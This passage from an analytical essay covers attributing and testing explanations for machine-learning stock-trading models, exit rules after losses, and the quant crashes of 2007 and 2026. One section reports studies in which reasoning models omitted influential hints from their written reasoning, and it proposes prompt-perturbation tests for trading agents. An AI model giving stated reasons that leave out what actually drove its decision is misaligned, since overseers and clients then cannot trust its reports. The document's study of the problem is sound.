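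The last stage is the Sharpe ratio. If the portfolio has an average return of μ and a volatility of σ, and a feature contributes a to the average and b to the volatility, its contribution to the Sharpe ratio is

(σa − μb) / σ²

In a profitable portfolio, a feature can help by raising the average return or by lowering the volatility. An analyst can see at which stage a feature helped or hurt, which a Shapley value for the Sharpe ratio alone wouldn't show.

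Liang and colleagues applied this to boosted trees and a neural network, retrained every year, that traded the stocks of 346 large American companies daily from 2006 to 2024. The trades would profit if a stock returned to normal after moving further than its factors implied. The network earned 6.0% a year before costs, but it replaced so much of its portfolio each day that trading costs reduced that by 3.4 percentage points. Thirteen of its 18 features contributed positively to the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only six did after costs. The two that lowered the ratio most after costs were the stock's latest unexplained movement and a prediction of its next one.

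To check the shortcut, they estimated Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio from more than 500 combinations of features. The shortcut's contributions had a correlation with the Shapley values of about 0.76 for the boosted trees and 0.90 for the network, so it is a good substitute for the network and a rougher one for the trees. The shortcut measures the effect of small changes around the fund's actual strategy, while Shapley values measure the effect of removing features entirely, so the two can differ even when both are calculated correctly. Unlike Shapley values, the shortcut's contributions needn't add up exactly to the Sharpe ratio.

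### Trading on the attributions

If these contributions only reflected past luck, using them to adjust the models should not improve trading. Liang and colleagues tested this using only information from before each trading year. They increased the influence of features that had recently raised the Sharpe ratio after costs and reduced the influence of those that had lowered it. They tried four versions of this rule on each model, varying whether they carried earlier years' adjustments forward and whether they averaged the contributions from both models.

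| | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, original | 1.31 | 0.575 | 26.7% |
| Neural network, adjusted | 1.15 | 0.825 | 13.0% |
| Boosted trees, original | 1.02 | 0.618 | 13.2% |
| Boosted trees, adjusted | 1.17 | 0.756 | 14.1% |

These are each model's best results from four versions, so they probably overstate what a fund could have expected from choosing one version in advance. The other three versions raised the trees' ratio only to between 0.66 and 0.67, and the network's to between 0.66 and 0.78. Still, all four versions improved both models, and seven of the eight improvements were statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

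The network improved because it traded half as much, and its bets became worse before costs. This fits with which contributions persisted from year to year. The features that caused the most trading in one year nearly always did so in the next, with a typical correlation of 0.99 for the network and 0.94 for the trees. Contributions to the Sharpe ratio after costs were much less stable, with typical correlations of only 0.22 for the network and 0.31 for the trees. The trees' results improved before costs while their turnover rose slightly, so their improvement is better evidence that the contributions are informative about stock returns.

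The exact sizes of the contributions mattered little. When Liang and colleagues used only whether each feature had helped or hurt, the same rules still produced ratios of 0.78 for the network and 0.73 for the trees. A firm should therefore be cautious about telling a client that one feature contributed twice as much as another, even if it can compute both contributions precisely.

An opaque model's returns can be attributed to its inputs after the fact. Liang and colleagues divided a neural network's performance after trading costs among its inputs, and the results were informative enough to improve later trading. It is harder to tell reliably which inputs were good reasons to buy. A feature that raised the Sharpe ratio after costs in one year typically had only about a 55% chance of doing so again in the next, and most single-year contributions were too small to distinguish from noise. A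 firm could still use these methods to show its client that, over many years, a feature had added more in trading costs than it earned.

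## Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation can persuade people because it fits what they already think about investing, even if the model computed something quite different. Suppose the engineer tells the client that the model bought the pump maker because the stock was cheap after a bad year. The client will probably believe her, because many well-known investors buy such stocks. But she would have sounded just as convincing if she had cited low debt or a growing order book.

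Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation lets the engineer predict what the model will do when its inputs change, and she can check those predictions in seconds on the working copy from her replay. Checking whether cheap pump makers tend to rise takes years of returns.

### Changing the supposed reason

The most direct test is to change the input that the explanation credits and run the model again. If a low price-to-book ratio added 0.7 points to the pump maker's 1% forecast, the forecast should drop to about 0.3% when the engineer gives the stock an average ratio. It needn't be exactly 0.3%, because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of features and this test uses only one. But if the forecast falls only to 0.95%, or rises, the explanation is doubtful.

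She should also pick some features at random from those she didn't name and change them by the same number of standard deviations. If those changes move the forecast just as much, cheapness had no special influence on it.

An input can fail this test even though it mattered, because another input may take its place. Suppose a network forecasts 1% for any stock that is cheap relative to either its assets or its earnings, with no bonus for being cheap on both, and adds 0.5 points for low debt. A company with all three features gets 1.5%. The engineer tries out two possible reasons:

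| Supposed reason | Forecast without it | Forecast with nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap relative to assets | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Low debt | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the assets measure doesn't change the forecast, which favors low debt as the explanation, but the assets measure alone can produce a 1% forecast and low debt alone only 0.5%, which favors the assets measure. Researchers call the first test comprehensiveness (how far the output falls without the supposed reason) and the second sufficiency (how far it falls when only that reason remains). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes both and notes that different tests can rank the same two explanations differently. The engineer should pick the test that fits the client's question before she sees the results. A client who asks whether the fund would have bought the stock anyway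 needs the first test, and one who asks whether cheapness was reason enough needs the second. She should also remove closely related inputs together. In this example, removing both measures of cheapness lowers the forecast to 0.5%.

The changed inputs may also describe something that can't exist, as with the correlated features described earlier. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) warns that LIME, which adds noise to the inputs, can produce a yield curve (the interest rates on bonds of different lengths) that is impossible given the earlier data. Suppose the pump maker's shares fell 20% last year and its price-to-book ratio is 0.8. If the engineer sets last year's return to zero but leaves the ratio alone, the two numbers are inconsistent, because with the same accounts a flat price would have made the ratio 1.0. She can change both numbers together, or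 find real companies that resemble the pump maker in everything except valuation and compare their forecasts. With a hundred features, though, she may not find a close match.

### What correlated inputs do to the answer

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) tested Kernel SHAP on simulated data for which they could compute the correct attributions, since nobody knows these for a real opaque model. Kernel SHAP fills in missing features as if they were unrelated to the known ones. In a linear model with three features, this worked well when the features were unrelated. Once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05, every alternative they tried did better, and stock features are often far more correlated than that.

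In a harder test with ten features, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.182. The best alternative, which estimates from the data how the features move together, had an average error of 0.199. Tree SHAP's error was almost the same as Kernel SHAP's, at 1.181.

They also tried a model that predicts mortgage defaults from customers' bank balances and transactions. They sorted its 28 features into 12 groups of related features and added up the Shapley values in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. A bank could therefore have given the customer opposite explanations for the same decision, depending on which method it used.

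However, the word "error" is a little unfair to Kernel SHAP here, because Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the original definition of SHAP, under which a feature gets credit for what it reveals about the others. The earlier formula, 5x₁ − 4x₂, shows how much the definition matters. Here x₁ and x₂ measure how cheap a stock is relative to its assets and to its earnings, and the two scores are almost always equal. For a stock that scores 1 on both, the forecast is 1%. A method that treats the features as unrelated credits x₁ with +5 percentage points and x₂ with −4. Under the original definition, each gets about +0.5, because knowing either score is enough to predict the forecast. The contribution of x₂ changes sign, although both calculations are correct.

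The useful answer depends on what the investigator wants to predict. If the data supplier got only the earnings wrong, and the stock wasn't cheap on that measure, the correct forecast was 5%, and only the method that gave −4 predicts this. If she wants to know what the model would have forecast for a company with an ordinary valuation, both measures change and the forecast falls to zero. The two methods agree here, because 5 − 4 and 0.5 + 0.5 both equal 1. Reporting one total for a group of related features therefore removes much of the disagreement, but not all. The mortgage customer's explanation changed sign even after the grouping, perhaps because features in different groups were still related.

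### Comparing attribution methods

An investigator can also explain the same forecast with a second method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One interviewee described a loan refusal for which one method showed a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another showed it as a reason to approve.

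Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, and another covered criminal defendants with seven. For a neural network that rated the defendants' risk of reoffending, ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants, possibly because more features allow more ways to disagree. It was also at least as bad for neural networks as for a simpler linear model. When the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

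Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model forecasts 2% for any stock with a price-to-book ratio below 1 and zero for the rest, and the pump maker's ratio is 0.8. A gradient method measures how fast the forecast changes when an input changes slightly. It gives the ratio a score of zero, because a ratio of 0.81 would give the same forecast. A Shapley value that compares the pump maker with an average stock, whose ratio is 2, attributes the full 2 percentage points to the ratio, because the model forecasts zero for the average stock. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if both methods compute the same quantity, and that the most commonly reported disagreements don't meet this condition. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the features in the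 same way and treat missing features alike.

The engineer should also run the same method more than once. Kernel SHAP draws a random sample of stocks to fill in missing features, so two runs can give different answers for the same model and the same stock. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this source of variation from differences between models by repeating the calculation with five random samples of 100 examples each. If the main reason for buying the pump maker changes from one sample to the next, the explanation has failed even without a comparison with a second program, though a larger sample may fix the problem.

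If two methods compute the same quantity and disagree, at least one of them is a bad approximation. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the methods may share a flaw. Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP had almost identical errors in the ten-feature test, so an engineer who checked one against the other might have found nothing wrong.

### Comparing retrained copies

The next test is to retrain the model with different random seeds and explain the same forecast with each copy. The explanation fails if the main reason keeps changing while the forecasts stay about equally accurate.

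*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did this with models that predict how a shipment will travel, training each kind of model 20 times. It compared copies in pairs, taking the five most important features in each and dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees), so two copies usually shared at least four of their top five features. For a basic neural network, the average was only 0.38, so two copies shared two or three.

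Different kinds of model averaged 0.44, well below the figures for copies of the same tree model, although their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. The correlations between their complete rankings were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, but only because most of the 47 features barely mattered in any of the models. A firm that reports the correlation between complete rankings can therefore make its explanations look much more stable than they are.

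*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and found that the order of importance was unstable for 23% of pairs of features. In the worst case, the two features swapped places about half the time. It argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging the importance scores across many models gives a steadier ranking, and about 25 models were enough to stabilize the averages in the study's simulated data. But that average describes all 25 models, and only one of them bought the pump maker. A fund can avoid this problem by trading on the average of all 25 forecasts, because the Shapley values of the average forecast are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values.

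There is also some evidence from stocks, where Liang and colleagues compared how much each feature contributed to the Sharpe ratio after costs in their boosted trees and in their neural network. In a typical year, the correlation between the two sets of contributions was 0.19, and about 56% of the features either helped in both models or hurt in both, only slightly better than chance. The match was closer for the features that mattered most, whose daily contributions had the same sign about 70% of the time. A firm's explanation is therefore more likely to be right if it names the one or two largest influences than if it ranks all 18.

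Failing this test doesn't make the explanation of the original purchase false, because only one version placed the order. But as with any tie between models, the firm shouldn't then tell the client that its data showed cheapness was a good reason to buy.

### Trying the explanation on other trades

An analyst who studies ten losing trades for long enough will find something they have in common. Suppose she checks 100 features that are unrelated to each other, and half of all stocks are above average on each. The chance that at least nine of the ten losers fall on the same side of at least one feature is about 89%, even if none of the features contributed to the losses. She needs to test any explanation she finds this way on trades she hasn't looked at yet.

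A claim about the model can be tested quickly. Suppose the analyst builds a small decision tree to approximate the network's forecasts for the 50 stocks in the portfolio, and the tree accounts for 90% of the variation in those forecasts. She can run both the tree and the network on 500 other stocks the same afternoon. If the tree accounts for only 30% of the variation there, it describes how the network forecasts the original 50 stocks but not the network's general rule.

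Claims about the market take much longer to test. Suppose she concludes that the model loses money because it buys indebted companies, which return 1 percentage point a month less than others. She can track a portfolio that buys companies with little debt and shorts indebted ones. If its volatility is 3% a month, she needs (2 × 3 / 1)² = 36 months of returns before a true difference of that size would typically be two standard errors from zero. Old data she didn't use can replace some of those months, if nobody has already searched that data for patterns.

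An explanation that passes may also stop being true. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes earlier research that applied SHAP to a model of returns on real estate investment trusts, which own property and trade like shares. The importance of the main variables changed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the COVID-19 pandemic. An analyst who tested her explanation of a 2019 trade on data from 2020 might have rejected it, even though it was right for 2019.

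In Liang and colleagues' neural network, the features that helped performance before trading costs in one year barely predicted which would help in the next. The typical correlation was 0.07, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.39 for the boosted trees. When the researchers added up the contributions over several years at a time, the network's correlations became mostly negative, so features that had helped in one period tended to do worse in the next. There were only a few of these longer periods, and they overlap, so I wouldn't conclude that the reversal is real.

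### Checking whether it could be chance

Even if the attribution method works perfectly, luck alone can make a feature seem to have earned money. Liang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether each feature's contribution to the Sharpe ratio was distinguishable from zero in each of 19 years. They drew five-day blocks of a year's results at random to build 4,999 alternative versions of that year, then used the variation among the versions to judge significance. At the 5% level, a feature with no effect has a 5% chance of looking significant, and about half of these false alarms make the feature look helpful and half make it look harmful.

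| | Significantly helped | Significantly hurt | Expected by chance in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, before costs | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| Trees, after costs | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Network, before costs | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Network, after costs | 10 | 23 | 9 |

The trees had 278 contributions to test and the network had 342. Overall, between 7% and 10% were significant, more than the 5% expected by chance. If the tests were independent, luck would produce at least 28 significant contributions before costs, as the trees had, less than one time in a thousand. It would produce at least 24, as the network had, about 6% of the time. The tests aren't fully independent, because all the features in a given year share the same market, so both results are somewhat less surprising. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

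The results therefore support the claim that some features affected performance, but they are much less useful for identifying which ones. Chance alone would produce about 14 significant results for the trees, so up to half of the 28 may be false alarms. If a firm shows a client one of these results, the odds that the feature affected performance may be little better than even.

After costs, the network had 23 significantly harmful contributions, far more than the nine expected by chance, but only 10 significantly helpful ones. This is fairly good evidence that some features lost the network money. It is almost no evidence that any particular feature made money after costs, though a client who asks why the fund bought a stock usually wants to hear about one that did.

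Most features that failed the test could still have had real effects, because a year is too short to detect them. Even a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would pass this kind of test in only about one year out of six, and a single feature usually contributes much less than that. The test also treats the trained model and its SHAP values as fixed, so it accounts for luck in the returns but not for the possibility that a retrained copy would have used different features.

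A firm can easily misuse significance tests by running many of them and reporting the best result. If 18 independent features have no effect, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance threshold in a given year is about 60%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.28% for each feature. Naming the feature to be tested before looking at the results is better, if the firm can do it.

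### When the trader gives its own reasons

All this is still necessary when a language-model agent writes out its reasons for a trade in plain English, because those reasons are more output from the same network. Training a network to write convincing text about investments doesn't necessarily train it to describe its own calculations.

The firm can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites, just as it would change a feature. Suppose the agent writes that it bought the pump maker because orders grew by 12%. An engineer changes the growth figure in the prompt to zero, leaves everything else alone, and runs each version 100 times, because the agent's decisions can vary from run to run. If the agent buys in 70 runs with the original figure and 68 with the changed one, the difference could easily be due to chance, and there is no sign that order growth mattered. If it buys in only 20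 runs with the changed figure, order growth clearly affected the decision.

She should also keep every stated reason and change something the agent didn't mention. She might hide the company's name, list the stocks in a different order, or delete a remark that a famous investor owns the shares. If the agent then buys in only 30 runs out of 100, its stated reasons left out something that influenced the decision. This test is more revealing, because an agent can mention several things that mattered and still omit the most important one.

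*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar experiment. Researchers gave DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

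*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. It asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, the same question with the two things swapped. Some models systematically contradicted themselves by giving the same answer both times, with a reasonable-sounding argument for each. This happened for 13% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had usually left out the hints in the earlier test, so a fund that ran only this test could have become far too confident in the model's explanations.

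The experiments show that a model can write fluent, sensible reasoning that leaves out something that changed its answer. But neither experiment involved trading, and companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, so I don't think the percentages are a good guide to how often a trading agent's reasons are false today. A fund therefore has to test the particular version and prompt it uses.

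A firm can also use a language model to describe the forecasts of a different model. This is easier to check, because an engineer can compare each sentence with the attributions. If the text gives cheapness as the reason for the purchase but the Shapley value for cheapness is negative, the text is wrong. A description that matches the attributions still repeats any mistakes in them, and good prose may make people less likely to look for those mistakes.

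### What the trading contests can show

Most of the public evidence on language-model traders comes from small contests. In Alpha Arena, a series of two-week contests, only six of 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money, Bloomberg reports. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing. It made only 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

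If each result were an independent coin toss, six or fewer profits out of 32 would happen about 0.03% of the time. The results weren't independent, though, because the models all traded US technology stocks, and two bad weeks for those stocks would hurt every model that had mostly bought them. Over only two weeks, luck also typically moves a fund's measured yearly Sharpe ratio up or down by about 5 points, so even an excellent trader could easily finish with a loss.

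The contests are better evidence of how the models behave, because trades can be counted without waiting for returns. The gap between 158 and 1,418 trades shows that the prompt left most of the trading style up to the model. A client who receives a copy of the prompt therefore learns little about why the fund traded as it did. The gap also suggests one source of the losses. If each trade were worth $1,000 and cost 0.05%, 1,418 trades would use up about 7% of a $10,000 account in two weeks, compared with 0.8% for 158 trades. A proper test of this would give the same model different limits on how often it could trade, rather than compare two different models.

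Bloomberg cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A winner in every contest is roughly what luck would produce with several models in each, so the medians are more informative. They suggest that a typical model loses money when used the way these contests use it, but they don't show how it would do inside a hedge fund with better data and cheaper trading.

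In a narrower benchmark, the investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches, and asks them about earnings. ChatGPT got the direction of earnings estimates right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far. Someone would need to compare that with a simple rule, such as always predicting a rise, before treating it as skill.

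Individual success stories are even weaker evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, whose agent made about 7% in 30 days with simulated money, with a drawdown of as much as 22% along the way. The S&P 500 rose about 4.5% over the same period. Nesler said that anyone could do as well through "dumb luck" on options. He had spent two and a half weeks teaching the agent how he thinks about risk, and repeatedly overrode its preference for large, stable companies. Anyone trying to explain its trades would have to work out which ideas came from the model and which from him.

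Testing on past data, the usual remedy for a short trading record, doesn't work well for a language model. A model trained in 2026 was trained on accounts of the March 2020 crash and may have memorised which stocks recovered, so both its simulated trades for that month and its stated reasons for them could reflect hindsight. Hiding names and dates may help, but a model could still recognise a famous crash from the prices alone. The remaining option is live trading, but ruling out luck would take about four years for an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, and the supplier will probably have withdrawn the model by then.

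## Deciding what to do with a losing position

The fund still owns 250,000 shares of the pump maker at $34, and someone has to decide what to do with them before the engineers finish testing explanations. If an analyst had picked the stock, her memo might have predicted that pump orders would recover by spring. If orders were still falling when spring came, her reason for owning the shares would be gone, regardless of the price.

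The model's 1% forecast has no such condition. It was an estimate of an average, and the stock is so volatile that almost any one-month result, including the 15% fall, is consistent with it.

The system may also respond to the loss by buying more. A model that favours cheap stocks will usually give the pump maker a higher forecast at $34 than at $40. Even if the forecast stays the same, the shares are now worth only 1.7% of a slightly smaller fund, so an optimiser that targets the full 2% will buy another $1.5 million. That could turn out well, but a firm that relies on its model to exit losing positions may end up with larger ones.

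### What to check first

The firm can't use the forecast to decide when to give up on a position, so it has to look for the cause of the loss and base its action on that. It makes sense to start with the causes that engineers can prove in a few hours and leave the one that nobody can prove until last.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data or execution fault | A replay or order log turns up a wrong number, version or quantity | Stop new trades, correct the fault, then trade to the size that the right inputs give |
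| Unintended factor exposure | A regression attributes much of the loss to a factor the fund didn't mean to bet on | Hedge the factor, or reduce the position |
| Crowded trade | Stocks that similar funds own fall together, without news | Reduce if anyone could force the fund to sell; otherwise hold without adding |
| Changed market | Inputs or correlations move far outside the range in the training data, or forecasts fail across many stocks | Stop new trades and reduce; close if the model can't be repaired |
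| Bad luck | None of the above, and a loss of a size the firm expected to see sometimes | Hold |

A firm should check for faults first, because a faulty system may still be trading, as Knight's was. If it suspects a fault, it should stop new orders before it knows what is wrong. But a fault alone isn't a reason to sell the whole position. If the supplier's out-of-date accounts doubled the pump maker's forecast, and the corrected forecast is still 0.5%, the optimiser's formula gives a position of $7.8 million. The fund holds $8.5 million at the current price, so it would need to sell only about $0.7 million to correct the mistake.

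The earlier factor regression attributed 6.0 points of the 15.2% fall to the market. If the fund's clients hired it to pick stocks and not to bet on the market, it can sell short about $10.2 million of index futures ($8.5 million times 1.2, the stock's estimated sensitivity to the market) and keep its bet on the company. The hedge is cheap and easy to reverse, but it can't recover what the fund has already lost, and its accuracy depends on the sensitivity estimate. A fund that promises to beat an index has no reason to hedge the market, because its clients asked for that exposure.

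An exposure can also become riskier without any trading. Suppose a portfolio has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the momentum factor, whose volatility rises from 2% a month to 6%. Momentum alone then gives the portfolio a volatility of 3% a month instead of 1%. A Chinese fund manager quoted by 李 (2026) in *7月量化私募大回撤，幻方多只产品年内收益转负！* made roughly this argument about the losses of July 2026. He said investors blamed managers for owning too many technology stocks, but the risk had grown because momentum's volatility multiplied that month.

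Engineers can often detect a changed market without waiting for more returns. They can count how many stocks now have features outside the range in the training data, or check whether an exchange has restricted short selling. A few weeks of daily prices are also enough to estimate volatility and correlations fairly well, though far too few to estimate an average return. But a change in correlations shows only that the risk estimates are out of date. The forecasts may still be right, so the change is a stronger reason to reduce positions than to abandon the model.

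The firm attributes a loss to bad luck when the other checks find nothing, so its confidence in that conclusion depends on how well it searched. A loss can also have more than one cause. For example, a position can be too large because of a bad number and fall because other funds are selling. In that case, the firm should correct the size first and then decide what to do with the rest.

### How much a bad quarter reveals

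Many managers would rather skip the checks and decide based on the losses alone. Suppose a whole strategy has a volatility of 10% a year. If it is sound, its Sharpe ratio is 1, so it earns an average of 10% a year above cash. If it is broken, its Sharpe ratio is zero. At the start of a quarter, the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the strategy is broken. The strategy then loses 8% that quarter.

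Over a quarter, a sound strategy averages 2.5% and a broken one averages zero, and the volatility of either is 5%, because volatility grows with the square root of time. The loss is therefore 2.1 standard deviations below average for a sound strategy and 1.6 below for a broken one. If returns follow a bell curve, a broken strategy is more likely to produce this result by a factor of

e^((2.1² − 1.6²) / 2) ≈ 2.5

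The odds that the strategy is broken were 1 to 9 and are now about 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%. Even after a very bad quarter, the strategy is much more likely to be sound than broken.

For this strategy, a return of R% over T years multiplies the odds by e^(T/2 − R/10). To reach even odds in a single quarter, the strategy would have to lose about 21%. That loss is more than four standard deviations below average in either case, so the firm should first suspect that the volatility isn't 10%. If the strategy returned nothing, the odds would take about 4.4 years to become even, which is close to the four years that the (2/S)² rule gives for a Sharpe ratio of 1.

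The loss still justifies cutting the fund's positions by about 13%, which is probably far less than its clients have in mind. The strategy's expected return fell over the quarter from 9% a year (a 90% chance of a 10% return) to 7.8%, and the optimiser sizes positions in proportion to expected returns.

This answer depends a lot on the assumptions. A firm that tried hundreds of strategies on past data and kept the best might start with a 30% chance that its choice is broken, and the same loss would raise that to 52%. The meaning of "broken" also matters. If a broken strategy loses an average of 10% a year, perhaps because its trading costs exceed what it earns, the initial 10% chance that the strategy is broken rises to 36%. The expected return then drops from 8% to 2.9%, which would justify cutting positions by almost two thirds.

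Evidence other than returns can show much faster whether the strategy is broken. Suppose the engineers discover that a data supplier changed how it calculates an important feature at the start of the quarter, and the firm judges that such a discovery is ten times as likely if the strategy is broken. The probability that it is broken then rises from 22% to 74%. The tenfold figure is a guess, but it shifts the odds more than four years of zero returns would. Removing noise from the returns also helps. If half of their variance comes from a factor that earns nothing on average, hedging that factor raises the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 1.4 and cuts the time needed to tell a sound strategy from a broken one from four years to two.

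### Rules for getting out

Firms often set exit rules in advance so that nobody has to estimate these probabilities during a bad week. A rule can depend on the size of the loss, a change in the forecast, the time since the purchase, or the fund's total risk.

Loss limits are popular partly because they work without any explanation of the forecast. The drawback is that they also close sound strategies. If returns follow a bell curve and the firm watches continuously, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S will reach a given drawdown after an average of

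(e^(2Sd) − 2Sd − 1) / (2S²) years

where d is the drawdown divided by the yearly volatility. With a Sharpe ratio of zero the average is d² years. For the strategy with 10% volatility, that gives:

| Drawdown limit | Average time to reach it if sound | Average time to reach it if broken |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 7.5% | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years |

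A 5% loss limit barely distinguishes a sound strategy from a broken one. A 20% limit rarely closes a sound strategy, but a broken one runs for four years on average before the limit closes it, by which time it has lost a fifth of its peak value. No setting both keeps sound strategies open and closes broken ones early, because the limit uses only returns, and a few months of returns reveal little about whether a strategy is sound.

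A stop-loss on a single stock has the same weakness. The 10% stop-loss in the pump example would have saved the fund about $0.5 million if a program could have sold every share near $36. But even when the forecast is exactly right, the price will fall that far at some point during the month about 18% of the time, so a fund with a hundred such positions would needlessly sell around 18 of them every month. Each sale incurs trading costs and gives up a stock still forecast to rise. The price can also drop from $38 to $34 overnight, and the stop-loss then sells at $34. Investors may later dispute whether a stop-loss should have triggered a sale, as they did in a lawsuit over an AI trading system called K1.

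A firm can instead sell when the forecast falls. It then sells for the same kind of reason it bought, not just because the price has moved. But this rule depends on the model still working, which the firm doubts after a loss, and it won't catch a fault in the data because the fault affects the new forecast too. To avoid trading on changes that come only from retraining, the firm might buy at forecasts above 0.6% and sell only below 0.2%, accepting that it will hold some stocks for too long. The rule can't be used with a model that produces positions directly, without a forecast.

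Elapsed time is the exit condition that fits a learned model best, because the model's forecast covers a fixed period, such as one month. When the month is over, the firm can sell unless a new forecast would justify buying the stock that day. The firm then has to make a fresh decision about every position each month, but it doesn't respond to anything that happens in between, so it could hold a stock through a 40% fall. The rule also closes positions that needed six weeks to work. If the firm sold and rebought everything each month at a cost of 0.1% per trade, it would spend 2.4% of its assets a year, so it should trade only the stocks whose forecasts have changed enough.

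The last kind of rule cuts positions when the fund's total risk rises. In the optimiser's formula, positions shrink with the square of volatility, so if every stock becomes 50% more volatile, the fund should sell 56% of what it owns (before any limits on position size). The rule reacts within days and doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are right. But volatility tends to rise for every fund at once, and many funds follow similar rules, so a fund that uses this one will often sell at the same time as its competitors, when prices are worst.

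These rules can also conflict. After a sharp fall, a loss limit may require the fund to sell while the forecast rule requires it to buy, so the firm needs to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

### August 2007

Following the same exit rules as other funds can be expensive, as many quantitative funds found in August 2007. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes a week in which some of the most consistently profitable funds suffered unprecedented losses. Most of the worst-hit funds owned some stocks and sold others short in equal amounts, so that movements in the whole market would roughly cancel out. They lost heavily on Tuesday, August 7 and Wednesday, August 8, although the market hardly moved. On Friday the pattern reversed, and prices recovered much, but not all, of the ground. The following week, newspapers reported losses of between 5%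 and 30% for the month so far.

Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a very simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day it bought the stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better. The weight of each stock was

w = −(r − m) / N

where r is the stock's return on the previous day, m is the average return of all the stocks and N is the number of stocks. This formula has no hidden parts, and no algorithm fitted it to anything, but it lost money in the same week as the real funds. An investigator therefore doesn't need a fault in a complicated model to explain why such a model lost money that week.

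They suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind, possibly because it had lost money on mortgage-related investments and its lenders wanted cash. Its sales pushed down the prices of the stocks it owned, and buying back the stocks it had shorted pushed their prices up. Funds with similar portfolios lost money on both. Some then reached their own loss limits or had to reduce their borrowing, so they made the same trades and spread the losses further.

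An engineer at one of those funds could have replayed every trade on August 8 and attributed each forecast exactly to its input features without finding an error or learning the cause, which was in another firm's accounts. The most useful clue was that stocks with nothing in common except their popularity with quantitative funds were falling together on a quiet day.

Many funds cut their positions as the losses grew, which made the losses worse and caused the funds to miss part of Friday's rebound. For example, suppose a fund loses 9% in three days and its positions then gain 6% on Friday. The fund ends the week down 3.5% if it kept all its positions, and down 6.3% if it halved them on Thursday night. If the positions instead fall another 6% on Friday, the fund ends down 14.5% if it kept them all, and down 11.7% if it halved them.

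On Thursday, nobody knew whether Friday would bring gains or further losses. In a second study with the same title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios based on five well-known factors and concluded that the selling had begun in July and continued until the end of the year. A fund that held on because it expected the selling to end quickly would have gained on Friday, but its expectation would have been wrong.

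The second study also used about 805 million trades to examine how easily funds could buy and sell. A simulated market maker lost money during the week of August 6 but made money before and after, which suggests that real market makers withdrew from August 8 because trading had become unprofitable. That would have left fewer buyers for the funds that had to sell. In the simulations, traders who bought falling stocks earned more the longer they could hold them. A fund with borrowed money and nervous lenders can't choose to hold longer, however good its model is.

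Khandani and Lo describe both accounts as tentative, because all their evidence is indirect. In 2007 they wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened. A year later they thought even the people directly involved may not have understood the wider situation they were trading in.

### The quant losses of June and July 2026

Quantitative funds lost money together again in the summer of 2026, when investors sold chipmakers and other stocks that had risen with the AI boom. Goldman Sachs estimated that systematic managers, who trade by algorithm, were up 14.4% for the year on June 22 but only 10.8% by early July, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026). Goldman put the loss for funds run by human stock pickers at 2.2% over the same period, and described crowded trades as a problem for both groups.

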